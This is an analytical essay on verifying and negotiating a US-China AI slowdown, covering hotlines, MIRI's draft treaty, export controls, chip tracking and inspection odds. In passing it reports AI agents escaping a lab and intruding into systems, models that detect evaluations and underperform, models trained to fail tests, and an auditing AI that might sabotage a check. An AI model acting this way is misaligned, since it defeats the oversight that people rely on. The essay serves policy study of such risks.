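Suppose AI agents escape from an American laboratory, as OpenAI's did in July, and break into a Chinese bank. The bank's engineers can see that the attack comes from the United States, but not whether anyone ordered it. A quick message from Washington admitting to an accident might keep Beijing from retaliating.

For the channel to work, both governments have to know what to report and how to respond to a report. Neither has said publicly who would staff it, which incidents count or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. It is also unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about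 an intrusion like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

An honest report of an accident also gives a rival some idea of what a secret model can do, so the trade-off between transparency and security applies even to a telephone call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information, though he thinks distrust could delay even that.

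Sinai's monitors could also check each side's claims, which this channel cannot do. When an Israeli major reported Egyptian helicopters, staff at two other posts could tell him he was wrong. If Washington sent a message about an escaped model, no outside witness would confirm it, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it. Either government could also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

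### Shenzhen, and who decides to fire

On 10 November Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that this included no commitment to slow AI development. A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for the AI talks.

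Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule against launching a *major* operation without a human. A drone that picks its own target would break the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one.

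The Chinese government's account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Xi calls for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. That report does not mention military decisions, so the claim of a military agreement rests on Bessent's account. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, a week after Bessent spoke, neither side had explained how the rule would work.

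A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) takes that agreement as a starting point for further cooperation. Both governments included the agreement in their published accounts. The 2026 understanding would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but it is less well documented.

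If both armies kept to the understanding, it would be a small capability pullback, since each would refrain from using AI in a particular way but could still build and improve the systems. Neither army is known to have planned to let AI start a major operation by itself, so neither has obviously given anything up. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a missile looks the same whether an officer or a program decided to fire it.

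The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.

### What China wants

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries could compete over AI but "may cooperate even more". The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports him saying that they should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". The last remark was probably aimed at American export controls on chips. Xi wanted both countries to prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control, but he did not suggest slowing its development.

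His worries overlap with Washington's. Bessent had named weaponisation and runaway AI as the two risks that needed the presidents' attention. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) wrote after the May summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising".

Chinese state media were more suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported that they and other commentators attributed the American interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected tighter American controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. State media have reason to say this whether or not it is true, but a government that believes it will make few concessions to have the controls lifted.

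Both governments now describe their relationship as one of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". A freeze at present positions would be hard to reconcile with that description, because the country that is behind would give up more. Suppose the best Chinese models are six months behind the best American ones. China can hope to catch up if the race continues, but a freeze would keep it behind for as long as the agreement lasts.

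Egypt faced a similar situation in 1974, when Israel still held more than nine-tenths of Sinai. Sadat could accept a first step that left Egypt at a large disadvantage because he expected further steps. When Egypt accepted permanent limits on its army in 1979, the treaty also promised it the whole peninsula. An AI agreement that started from American superiority would need to give China a similar prospect of improving its position.

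Soviet history may make Chinese officials warier. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, an American who works on AI policy, recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow took after the Cuban crisis to start managing their nuclear rivalry together. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. Arms control did not bring down the Soviet Union, and one remark is weak evidence of policy. Still, the 1987 missile treaty, Anthropic's chosen precedent for a verified slowdown, came four years before the Soviet collapse, so it may appeal less to Chinese officials than to Anthropic.

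### From a narrow ban to a full pause

The third step in Amodei's plan is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. The possible agreements range from narrow bans to a full pause. The examples below, which are not Amodei's own, illustrate why the later agreements are harder to reach.

| Example | What each side gives up | What a cheat could gain |
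|---|---|---|
| AI never decides to launch a nuclear weapon | Almost nothing, since neither government wants to hand over that decision | Very little |
| No release of models that help strangers make biological weapons | Some open releases and some useful biology | Customers, but no strategic lead |
| A fixed wait before a new model may do AI research | Weeks or months of progress with each model | A lead that grows with each model |
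| No training of more capable models | All planned progress, and much of the return on new data centres | Perhaps a decisive lead |

The first two need little verification, because a government that broke them would mainly endanger itself, but the second requires both countries to agree on a test for which models are dangerous. The third covers work done inside companies, so a breach may leave no outside trace. With a full pause, a single hidden data centre could decide the outcome, and the parties would also need to agree on when the pause ends.

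Under Amodei's plan, American companies would move first, and Anthropic already has, by admitting evaluators without waiting for others. In a narrow ban, each government restrains itself in return for the other's restraint, and if one breaks the ban, the other can drop it the same day and lose little. A breach of a full pause would be harder to remedy, because the other government might learn of it only after it had lost. Amodei opposes a full pause, so his plan is more useful as a guide to the lower levels. Egypt and Israel also began with a limited step, moving a few kilometres of front line in 1974 and leaving peace for later.

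### A draft agreement to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, instead proposes starting with a halt that might last for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement that aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone has shown how to do so safely. People could go on using existing AI.

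The draft limits the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Anyone could train with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that upper limit, so frontier developers in both countries would have to stop most of their work.

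Under the draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft sets the limit there because so few chips would take years to train a forbidden model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. By a rough calculation, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the upper one. To train a forbidden model in a month, someone would have to link nearly 800 chips, which are much harder to hide than 16.

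Scher and colleagues propose introducing the limits in stages, building up from present conditions to the full agreement. Some of the order follows from the design, because inspectors cannot confirm that a country's chips are idle or doing permitted work until they know where the chips are. Finding and counting the chips therefore has to come before any limit that either side would rely on.

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead together as the first members of an executive council, so neither would have to go first. Each could use its own intelligence services and the agreement's inspectors to check that the other was not secretly racing ahead. Other countries could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The draft provides for responding to a breach with sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and finally with action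 to disrupt the forbidden project.

Those penalties would work best against smaller countries. If the United States or China broke the agreement, only the other could compel it to stop, at the risk of a serious conflict. Egypt and Israel were in much the same position, since the monitors in Sinai could not punish anyone either. But the desert between them gave each country time to prepare.

Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would cede America's technological lead, which partly answers the Chinese objection. A common ceiling below today's frontier would stop the leader from pulling further ahead, but the two sides would still be unequal because American companies would keep their better existing models and have more chips to run them on.

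It is also uncertain when the draft agreement would end. In 1979 Egypt knew the date by which Israel would leave, but here the parties would have to wait until somebody solved a scientific problem, and they might never agree that anyone had. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. They also warn that better algorithms will let developers do more with the same amount of computing. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore restrain developers less in 2026 than in 2025. This problem has become more pressing since they wrote, because AI now does a growing share of the work of finding better algorithms.

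### The threat of throttling

A bargain can also start with a threat. Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, argue that China will refuse permanent second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. The most obvious target is China's supply of computing power.

The United States would move first under this approach, but only by making the threat, which requires little sacrifice until it has to be carried out. If China agreed to pace its developers, it would escape the throttling and American developers would slow down too. Verification would have to come before the relief, or China could promise to slow down, collect the chips and carry on as before. The natural penalty for a breach would be to carry out the threat. Washington could do that by order, without China's cooperation, which is an advantage over inspections that depend on China letting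 inspectors in.

China can also restrict exports. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The dispute ended with an exchange of concessions, the kind of trade this report examines. On 30 October 2025 the United States suspended a rule that extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China paused its latest rare-earth restrictions, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025).

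That exchange shows that the two governments can trade concessions on technology restrictions step for step. It was an easy case, though, because each government suspended only a recent measure, which it could restore within days. Even so, in September 2026 the White House was still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to what it considered appropriate levels.

A threat might also backfire. In 1979 Egypt's prime minister rejected a memorandum containing an American promise to Israel, largely because it treated Egypt as the likely offender, even though it only covered possible breaches. China's government, which asks for respect and fairness, would find it hard to be seen slowing its AI companies under American pressure. The offer might work better if Washington made the threat privately and let both governments announce the result as an equal exchange.

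### Chips as land

American export controls are the closest equivalent in AI to the Sinai. China wants what they withhold, the United States can relax them gradually, and both sides can see when it does. But some kinds of control are much easier to reimpose than others. The last column of this table is a judgement.

| What the United States could allow | How it could divide the concession | How easily it could take it back |
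|---|---|---|
| Renting computing power in data centres outside China | By the hour, chip or customer | Within a day |
| Buying chips up to a certain quality | By number, type or year | It could stop new deliveries, but China would keep the chips it had |
| Buying the newest chips | By number, type or year | The same, with greater harm if China broke its promises |
| Buying the machines that make advanced chips | By type of machine | Hardly at all, once Chinese factories were producing |

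Rented computing is the best concession to offer first, because the seller keeps the chips and can withdraw access. Israel, by contrast, could not take back land once Egypt's army had moved in. Chipmaking machines are the worst concession to offer first, because they would let China do without American chips permanently. Sold chips are in between. Developers need new ones every few years, so a steady supply resembles the oil that North Korea received, which the supplier could cut off if promises were broken.

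The United States has not used access to chips to bargain for Chinese restraint. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports that on 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and other companies could sell high-end chips to China if they gave the US government 25 per cent of the revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that he did not seem to have received anything from China in return. Six weeks earlier he had secured a trade truce without offering any chips. Israel, by contrast, obtained Egyptian commitments when it left the Sinai passes.

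Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s, the best chips it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The two countries had still not settled their disputes over chips and export controls when the presidents met, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

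The sparse H200 orders weaken the case for using chips as leverage. China began trying to make its own chips long before the American controls, and each year of progress reduces what it would concede to get foreign ones. But the H200 is a second-tier chip, and Beijing was reportedly limiting purchases. Chinese companies might respond very differently to an offer of the newest chips, or of rented computing that did not compete with Chinese factories. The United States has some years to use this leverage if Bessent is right about the size of the gap, and less time if the Chinese commentators are right.

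The larger difficulty is that a developer needs chips to break a promise to slow down. Each chip sent to China in return for restraint would make a breakout faster, whereas oil could not help North Korea build a bomb. The Sinai treaty addressed the same problem by limiting the tanks Egypt could keep on the land it got back, and monitors counted them. China could likewise receive chips only for permitted work in data centres that inspectors could visit. Beijing might see this as an insult to its sovereignty, as Egypt did before accepting the treaty's limits.

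Some of the most vocal supporters of a slowdown, including Amodei, want to keep the controls. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models, and that they should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. If the United States relaxes its controls and the talks then fail, it cannot regain the lead it lost. The controls also limit how much China could gain by cheating, which makes its promises safer to accept.

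This is a reasonable argument for keeping some of the controls during talks, as Israel kept its air bases until the end, but a poor one for keeping all of them permanently. The United States would then be asking China to slow down and stay behind in return for only American restraint, which China would have to trust while the United States held most of the computing power. Supporters of the controls would have to say what China could do to have them relaxed, and so far few have.

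### Does a slowdown favour China?

American critics of a slowdown fear the opposite, that China would use the time to overtake the United States. Scher and colleagues themselves estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Bessent says American laboratories have to stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

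The usual reply is that both countries could slow down together. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts suggest a deal like those over nuclear weapons, with verified limits on both sides. This answers the objection only if the verification works, and it may work less well in China. Journalists, whistleblowers and lawsuits regularly expose what American companies are doing, and Beijing can read what they reveal. China's government controls the press and can forbid laboratory staff from talking to foreigners. Washington would therefore need more formal inspections than Beijing to be equally sure, and Beijing would have more reason to suspect the inspectors of spying.

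Supporters can also point out that the United States could use part of its lead over China to slow down. If that lead is six months, Anthropic's six-week delay used up at most a quarter of it, and the other American laboratories did not stop. Small steps of this kind are possible without any agreement. Longer delays would soon use up the lead, so this argument cannot justify the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, which would need Chinese participation.

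China may also have its own reasons to join. A swarm of agents that took over the internet would harm Chinese banks too, and the Communist Party has at least as much to lose from an AI outside human control as any elected government. If Chinese leaders believe this, the two countries are closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would achieve more than pressure. Xi's repeated calls for human control are consistent with that belief but do not prove it, because they require no sacrifice from him.

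American critics fear that a slowdown would let China catch up, while Chinese critics fear that it would keep China behind. Both can be right, because they have different agreements in mind. A slowdown that nobody could verify would probably favour China, whereas a verified freeze with every chip control in place would favour the United States. Both governments would accept an agreement only if it let the gap narrow, but slowly enough that the United States would still be ahead if China cheated and Washington stopped at any stage.

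## What monitors could check in AI and who could send them

If cheating could go unnoticed for longer, Washington would want to keep a larger lead and could offer Beijing less. How soon a monitor would notice cheating depends heavily on what the two sides have given up. Training a giant model in secret requires a building full of chips and months of electricity, while secretly continuing to use an old model requires only a copy of it and enough chips to run it.

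### Six things a developer could give up

The table compares six pullbacks. Its entries are estimates that assume a competent cheat with a government's help. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Pullback | What an outsider could observe | How a cheat could hide | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not training beyond a limit | Chips, power use and training records | Train on undeclared chips, or disguise one large run as several small ones | A day to restart, then weeks or months of training |
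| Limiting compute for automated AI research | How the company divides its chips among jobs | Label the research as customer service or safety work | Minutes |
| Not releasing a model | Whether the public can get it | Use it in-house or lend it to a partner | A day |
| Restricting who may use a capability | Customer lists, filters and the answers to test requests | Invent customers, or give a government agency an unfiltered version | Minutes |
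| Removing a capability by further training | Test scores of the altered model | Keep the original, or train the model to do badly in tests | Minutes with the original, perhaps days without |
| Deleting a model's weights | The wiping of the copies the company produces | Keep another copy | Minutes with a copy, months without |

Only the training limit reliably gives the other side much warning, because a developer that breaks it still has to train the new model. Deleting weights is harder to verify, although it looks like the more serious concession. The weights of even a very large model fit on a portable drive, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, points out that people can copy them undetectably. A monitor who watches a company wipe a disk therefore cannot prove that no other copy exists.

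Attempts to remove a skill from a model can also fail or be undone. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers three methods: filtering the training data, making the model "unlearn" a subject, and training it to refuse. He finds serious robustness problems with all three. Nobody can currently put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do.

### One model, two purposes

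Shavit observes that training a model for a good purpose takes the same hardware as training one for a crime, and that the two differ at most in the code and data. This is much of the reason Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into their dead zone for arms control. The overlap between permitted and forbidden uses varies by capability.

A bank's security team and a thief could both ask a model to find a weakness in the bank's login page, and the requests would differ only in how the answer was used. Banning models from cyber attack work would stop the bank from finding its own weaknesses as well as stopping the thief. It makes more sense to restrict who can use the strongest models, offering them only to customers who can show that they own the systems they are testing. A monitor could check this by inspecting customer records and submitting test requests, but would learn little about a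 government's own hackers, who would not be on any customer list.

Biological design has the same problem, since a model that predicts how a virus might escape the immune system is useful to both a vaccine maker and a terrorist. But far fewer people need this capability. A developer could leave certain genetic data out of training, or reserve the capability for registered laboratories, and most of its customers would not notice. Inspectors could then check the training records for the forbidden data. This is probably the easiest of the three capabilities to give up.

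Automated AI research is the hardest to check. A model that can repair a bank's payment software can also write the training code for its successor, and safety researchers run many of the same experiments as other AI researchers. One rule that Scher mentions would limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. The rule would also make the model bad at ordinary programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

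Limiting what the model does inside the company may be more practical. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that inspectors examine the jobs using the most compute, limit how long AI agents may work unsupervised, and stop those agents from starting training runs. A company could follow all these rules and still sell its model to programmers.

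### Counting chips

Monitoring would start with everyone who owns a large number of AI chips declaring how many they have, where the chips are and what they are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the rest of the job into four questions: whether the declared computations happened as described, whether they obeyed the rules, whether the declared data centres ran anything else, and whether anyone has an undeclared data centre. A cheat will exploit whichever question the monitor is worst at answering, so answering the other three very well does not help much.

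A fairly good way to find unlisted data centres that use new chips is to record each chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre. Inspectors would have to cover only a handful of factories, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this tracking would be enough to control future supply, at least for the next few years.

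But millions of chips have already left those factories. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a thorough search could identify many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Fewer than 800 linked H100s could train a forbidden model in a month, according to the rough calculation for MIRI's draft agreement.

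Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI cites a *Financial Times* report that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips were smuggled within a few months. American prosecutors have also accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that was sending them on to China. Counting the chips in each country would also give the wrong answer, because companies can rent chips abroad. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China gets around export controls this way.

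### Visiting the data centre

Once a data centre is on the list, checking the chips in it is simple. The monitor picks serial numbers at random from the owner's declaration. Inspectors find those chips in the racks, compare the numbers and look for signs of tampering. They can leave sealed cameras to show whether anyone moves equipment before the next visit. Inspectors can also visit during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check that the building has no hidden rooms.

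*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this kind of inspection as usable now. Its weakness is that it relies on people, who cannot be in every data centre all the time. The strictest grade of audit, which would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

### Looking for a data centre that nobody declared

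A data centre is easiest to recognise from above by its cooling equipment. A centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chillers found on supermarkets and hospitals, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software searched satellite pictures for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

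Electricity records become less useful below about the same size. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, few enough to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres used more than a tenth of a megawatt, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much.

All of this assumes the owner is not trying to hide. A government could build underground, or put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, but their threshold for satellites rests on a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Hiding a site also requires other people's help. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which satellites would miss but only a few companies know how to build.

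### What were the chips doing?

A hall full of chips looks the same whether they are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. Shavit proposes having the chips keep a record that can be checked later. At random moments, a chip's built-in software briefly pauses the chip and copies the piece of the model in its memory. The software also stores a *hash*, a short code that anyone can calculate from the copy but nobody can use to reconstruct the copy. The developer keeps the copy, along with the data and settings used to train the model.

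When inspectors read the hashes on a chip, the developer has to produce a training record that accounts for each of them. The monitor tests the record by re-running only a small part of it, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training. The monitor starts from one saved version of the model, feeds in the data that supposedly came next, and checks whether the result matches the next saved version. The match is only approximate, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently each time, so a forged record with small discrepancies could pass.

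The developer will not want a rival to see its data, so the test has to run in a small data centre that both sides trust. The developer would make sure that no secrets leave the centre, and the monitor that the machines there give accurate results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

Other equipment could monitor the chips from outside. Power meters can show that a cluster used more electricity than its declared work required. Taps on the cables can sample the data passing between machines, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record that traffic as raw evidence, though only for chips the monitor knows about. Technicians could add meters and some taps to existing chips, whereas relying on features inside the chips might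 require replacing millions of them.

Baker and colleagues think a determined cheat could probably defeat all of these devices until engineers have done much more work on them. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (August 2026), Perrigo described the group working on the technology as small.

A simpler rule would let a data centre run models but not train them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The groups could still answer users, since text requires little data, but could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. This needs only small changes to existing technology, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody reconnects the cables.

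Doing the same job with software alone is much further off. The undated essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes three measures, any one of which might be enough. The monitor could account for more than 95 per cent of all computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs closely enough that less than 0.01 per cent of their capacity could carry hidden data. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

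### Testing models and questioning staff

A monitor could also test the models themselves. Testing only the public products would miss anything a developer uses in-house, and a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and substitute a less dangerous model. The monitor therefore has to verify that it is testing the same weights the company uses. Some Nvidia chips can already run an agreed program on secret data without revealing the data to the tester, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand a government determined to break in.

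Even when inspectors test the right weights, a low score proves little. Scher notes that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a model that does so may perform below its ability. A high score is more informative, because if a company has supposedly stopped improving its models and the next one scores much higher, inspectors have good reason to look at the company's training records.

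Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology. Inspectors could ask staff an agreed list of questions, then compare the answers with one another and with the records. Meta named 529 contributors to its Llama 3 model and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, so hiding a violation could require many people to keep quiet. To encourage them to talk, an agreement could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

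Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. He suggests offering asylum to informants' families, which might matter a good deal in China. But a small, carefully chosen team can keep a secret, and AI is reducing the number of people a project needs.

### How likely is a cheat to be caught?

Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s and promises to stay below the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft, but secretly uses 1,000 of them to train a forbidden model for a year. Running at half their top speed, those chips would perform about 16 times the permitted number of operations. Each chip has Shavit's recorder, which saves a hash once every ten days on average, and inspectors read the recorders on 20 randomly chosen chips each month.

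A chip in the secret run has about a 95 per cent chance of having saved at least one hash in the past 30 days. The chance that any given inspection exposes the run is therefore 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095. The chance that all 20 miss it is:

(1 − 0.0095)²⁰ ≈ 0.83

The first month's visit thus has a 17 per cent chance of catching the company. After *m* months the chance has risen to:

1 − (1 − 0.0095)²⁰ᵐ

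| Months of inspection | Chips read | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17% |
| 3 | 60 | 44% |
| 6 | 120 | 68% |
| 12 | 240 | 90% |

Monitors would need to read only 240 of the 100,000 chips for a 90 per cent chance of detection. The company could not avoid this by working faster. If it used 12,000 chips for a single month instead, monitors would have a 91 per cent chance of catching it in one visit.

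The delay is a bigger problem. The original run passes the limit after about three weeks, before the inspectors first arrive, and their chance of having caught it does not reach 50 per cent until the fourth month. To raise that chance to 90 per cent by the end of the first month, they would have to read about 240 chips in that month.

More visits to declared chips do not help if the secret run uses undeclared ones. If there is a 30 per cent chance of that, the chance of detection after a year falls from 90 to 63 per cent, and no number of visits could raise it above 70 per cent. Beyond a certain number of visits, the monitor should spend its money looking for undeclared data centres instead.

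Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors worldwide could give a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed 10 million chips. There are now twice as many, but most are slower than he expected, so his figure is probably still about right. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ would take roughly ten times as many inspectors, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips. Existing chips lack the recorder he proposed, so the system would still have to be built.

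Governments may not accept as many visits as the arithmetic requires. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal.

### What a count of chips misses

Even a perfect count of chips would leave several ways to gain a dangerous capability. One is to find a better algorithm, which lets a developer do more under the same limit. Scher cites a study that found developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and MIRI's draft would let anybody keep 16.

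Many ideas that work on eight chips fail on thousands, so a cheat would have to try them on a larger cluster, where a monitor is more likely to notice. Scher proposes that inspectors read the code of every large training run and look for methods that nobody had published before the agreement. A new method would then be hard to use except in a hidden data centre.

Because algorithms improve, any limit on training compute also has to fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with a fixed ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. As the ceiling falls, monitors have to find smaller data centres, and satellites are not much use for finding those with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. A monitoring system that worked well when the agreement began could therefore fail a few years later, even if no one breaks into it.

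A developer can also copy a rival's model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This takes far less computing than developing the same skills from scratch. MIRI's draft partly closes this gap by setting a lower cap of 10²³ operations on further training of an existing model. Only the company that owns the copied model is well placed to notice the copying, by looking for suspicious patterns among its customers.

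Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer publishes them, and many Chinese developers publish theirs. Mahmood (2026), testifying to Congress for the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate by Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If American companies alone gave up a capability for longer than that, a Chinese model with the same capability might be free to download.

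Stolen weights are worse still, because the thief gets the newest model without training anything. Scher doubts that any company's security would keep out a well-equipped government. Lawfare warns that an attacker could walk into a data centre shared by American and Chinese companies and plant a device. A dangerous model could therefore be stolen even if its developer never releases it, which is a reason to prefer limits on training to promises not to release.

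Even after a model is stolen, counting chips at least limits what the thief can do with it, because one copy needs few chips but thousands of copies working together need a great many.

### Who could send the inspectors?

In Sinai, the United States could provide the monitors because it was not a rival of Egypt or Israel. In an AI agreement with China, the United States would be a party, and no other country has both the technical skill and the trust of the two sides. Four kinds of monitor are possible, and the entries for them below are again estimates.

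| Monitor | Access | Independence | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese inspectors in each other's companies | Potentially complete | None, but each wants to find cheating | Poor | Months |
| A new international agency | Whatever the treaty allows | Good, if neither side controls its budget | Fair | Years |
| Inspectors from neutral states | Whatever both sides allow | Fair, since most states depend on trade with both | Fair | Perhaps a year |
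| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's | Weak while companies choose them | Good | Already at work in one company |

An AI Frontiers article argues that each country should send inspectors to work inside the other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. The inspectors could also question employees and examine equipment. The article argues that this could begin without new technology, because the companies already record most of what their staff and chips do. It compares the inspectors to the Americans and Russians who counted each other's warheads.

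Inspecting a company's code would give away much more than counting warheads does. AI Frontiers argues that governments can steal the code anyway, so inspections would add little risk. But if secrets leaked that easily, Chinese models would probably not have stayed seven months behind. A shortage of chips explains part of that gap, so the evidence is not conclusive, but American companies evidently still have something to protect. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore applies fully here.

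Baker and colleagues think developers would more readily trust a third party not to steal from them. But a new agency would take longer to set up and would have no spies or satellites of its own. Even the IAEA has often learned of violations from national governments. If the agency needed the Security Council's approval, the United States or China could veto it, as the Soviet Union threatened to do over Sinai. The two countries could avoid the Council as Egypt and Israel did, by creating the agency through a direct agreement and sharing the cost.

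Neutral countries could supply staff sooner than a new agency could train its own. Baker and colleagues suggest a national inspection office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews. A Swiss or Singaporean interviewer would have less reason than an American to leak a Chinese company's methods. But few people outside the leading companies can follow the code for a frontier training run, and many of those who can would like to work for those companies.

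Embedded evaluators already have the skills to serve as monitors, and there is a precedent for stationing monitors on site. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. But the regulator sends those inspectors, while Anthropic invited METR, and Beijing would have little reason to rely on an American non-profit invited by the company it was checking.

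A mixed arrangement is probably the most workable. The two governments could jointly appoint a small body, pay for it equally, and agree that neither can dismiss it alone. Its staff, mostly from third countries, would work inside the companies as embedded evaluators do now and report only whether each side was complying. Each government would keep using its own satellites and spies to look for hidden data centres, and could ask the body to visit a suspicious site. This would leave the search for undeclared chips to the intelligence services, which are best at it, and keep rivals' officials out of the laboratories.

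AI might eventually do some of the inspecting. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI auditor could read a company's secrets, give its verdict and then have its memory wiped, which is impossible with a human inspector. But each side would distrust a model the other had built, and Scher warns that a reviewing AI might be tricked, lack the skill or even sabotage the check.

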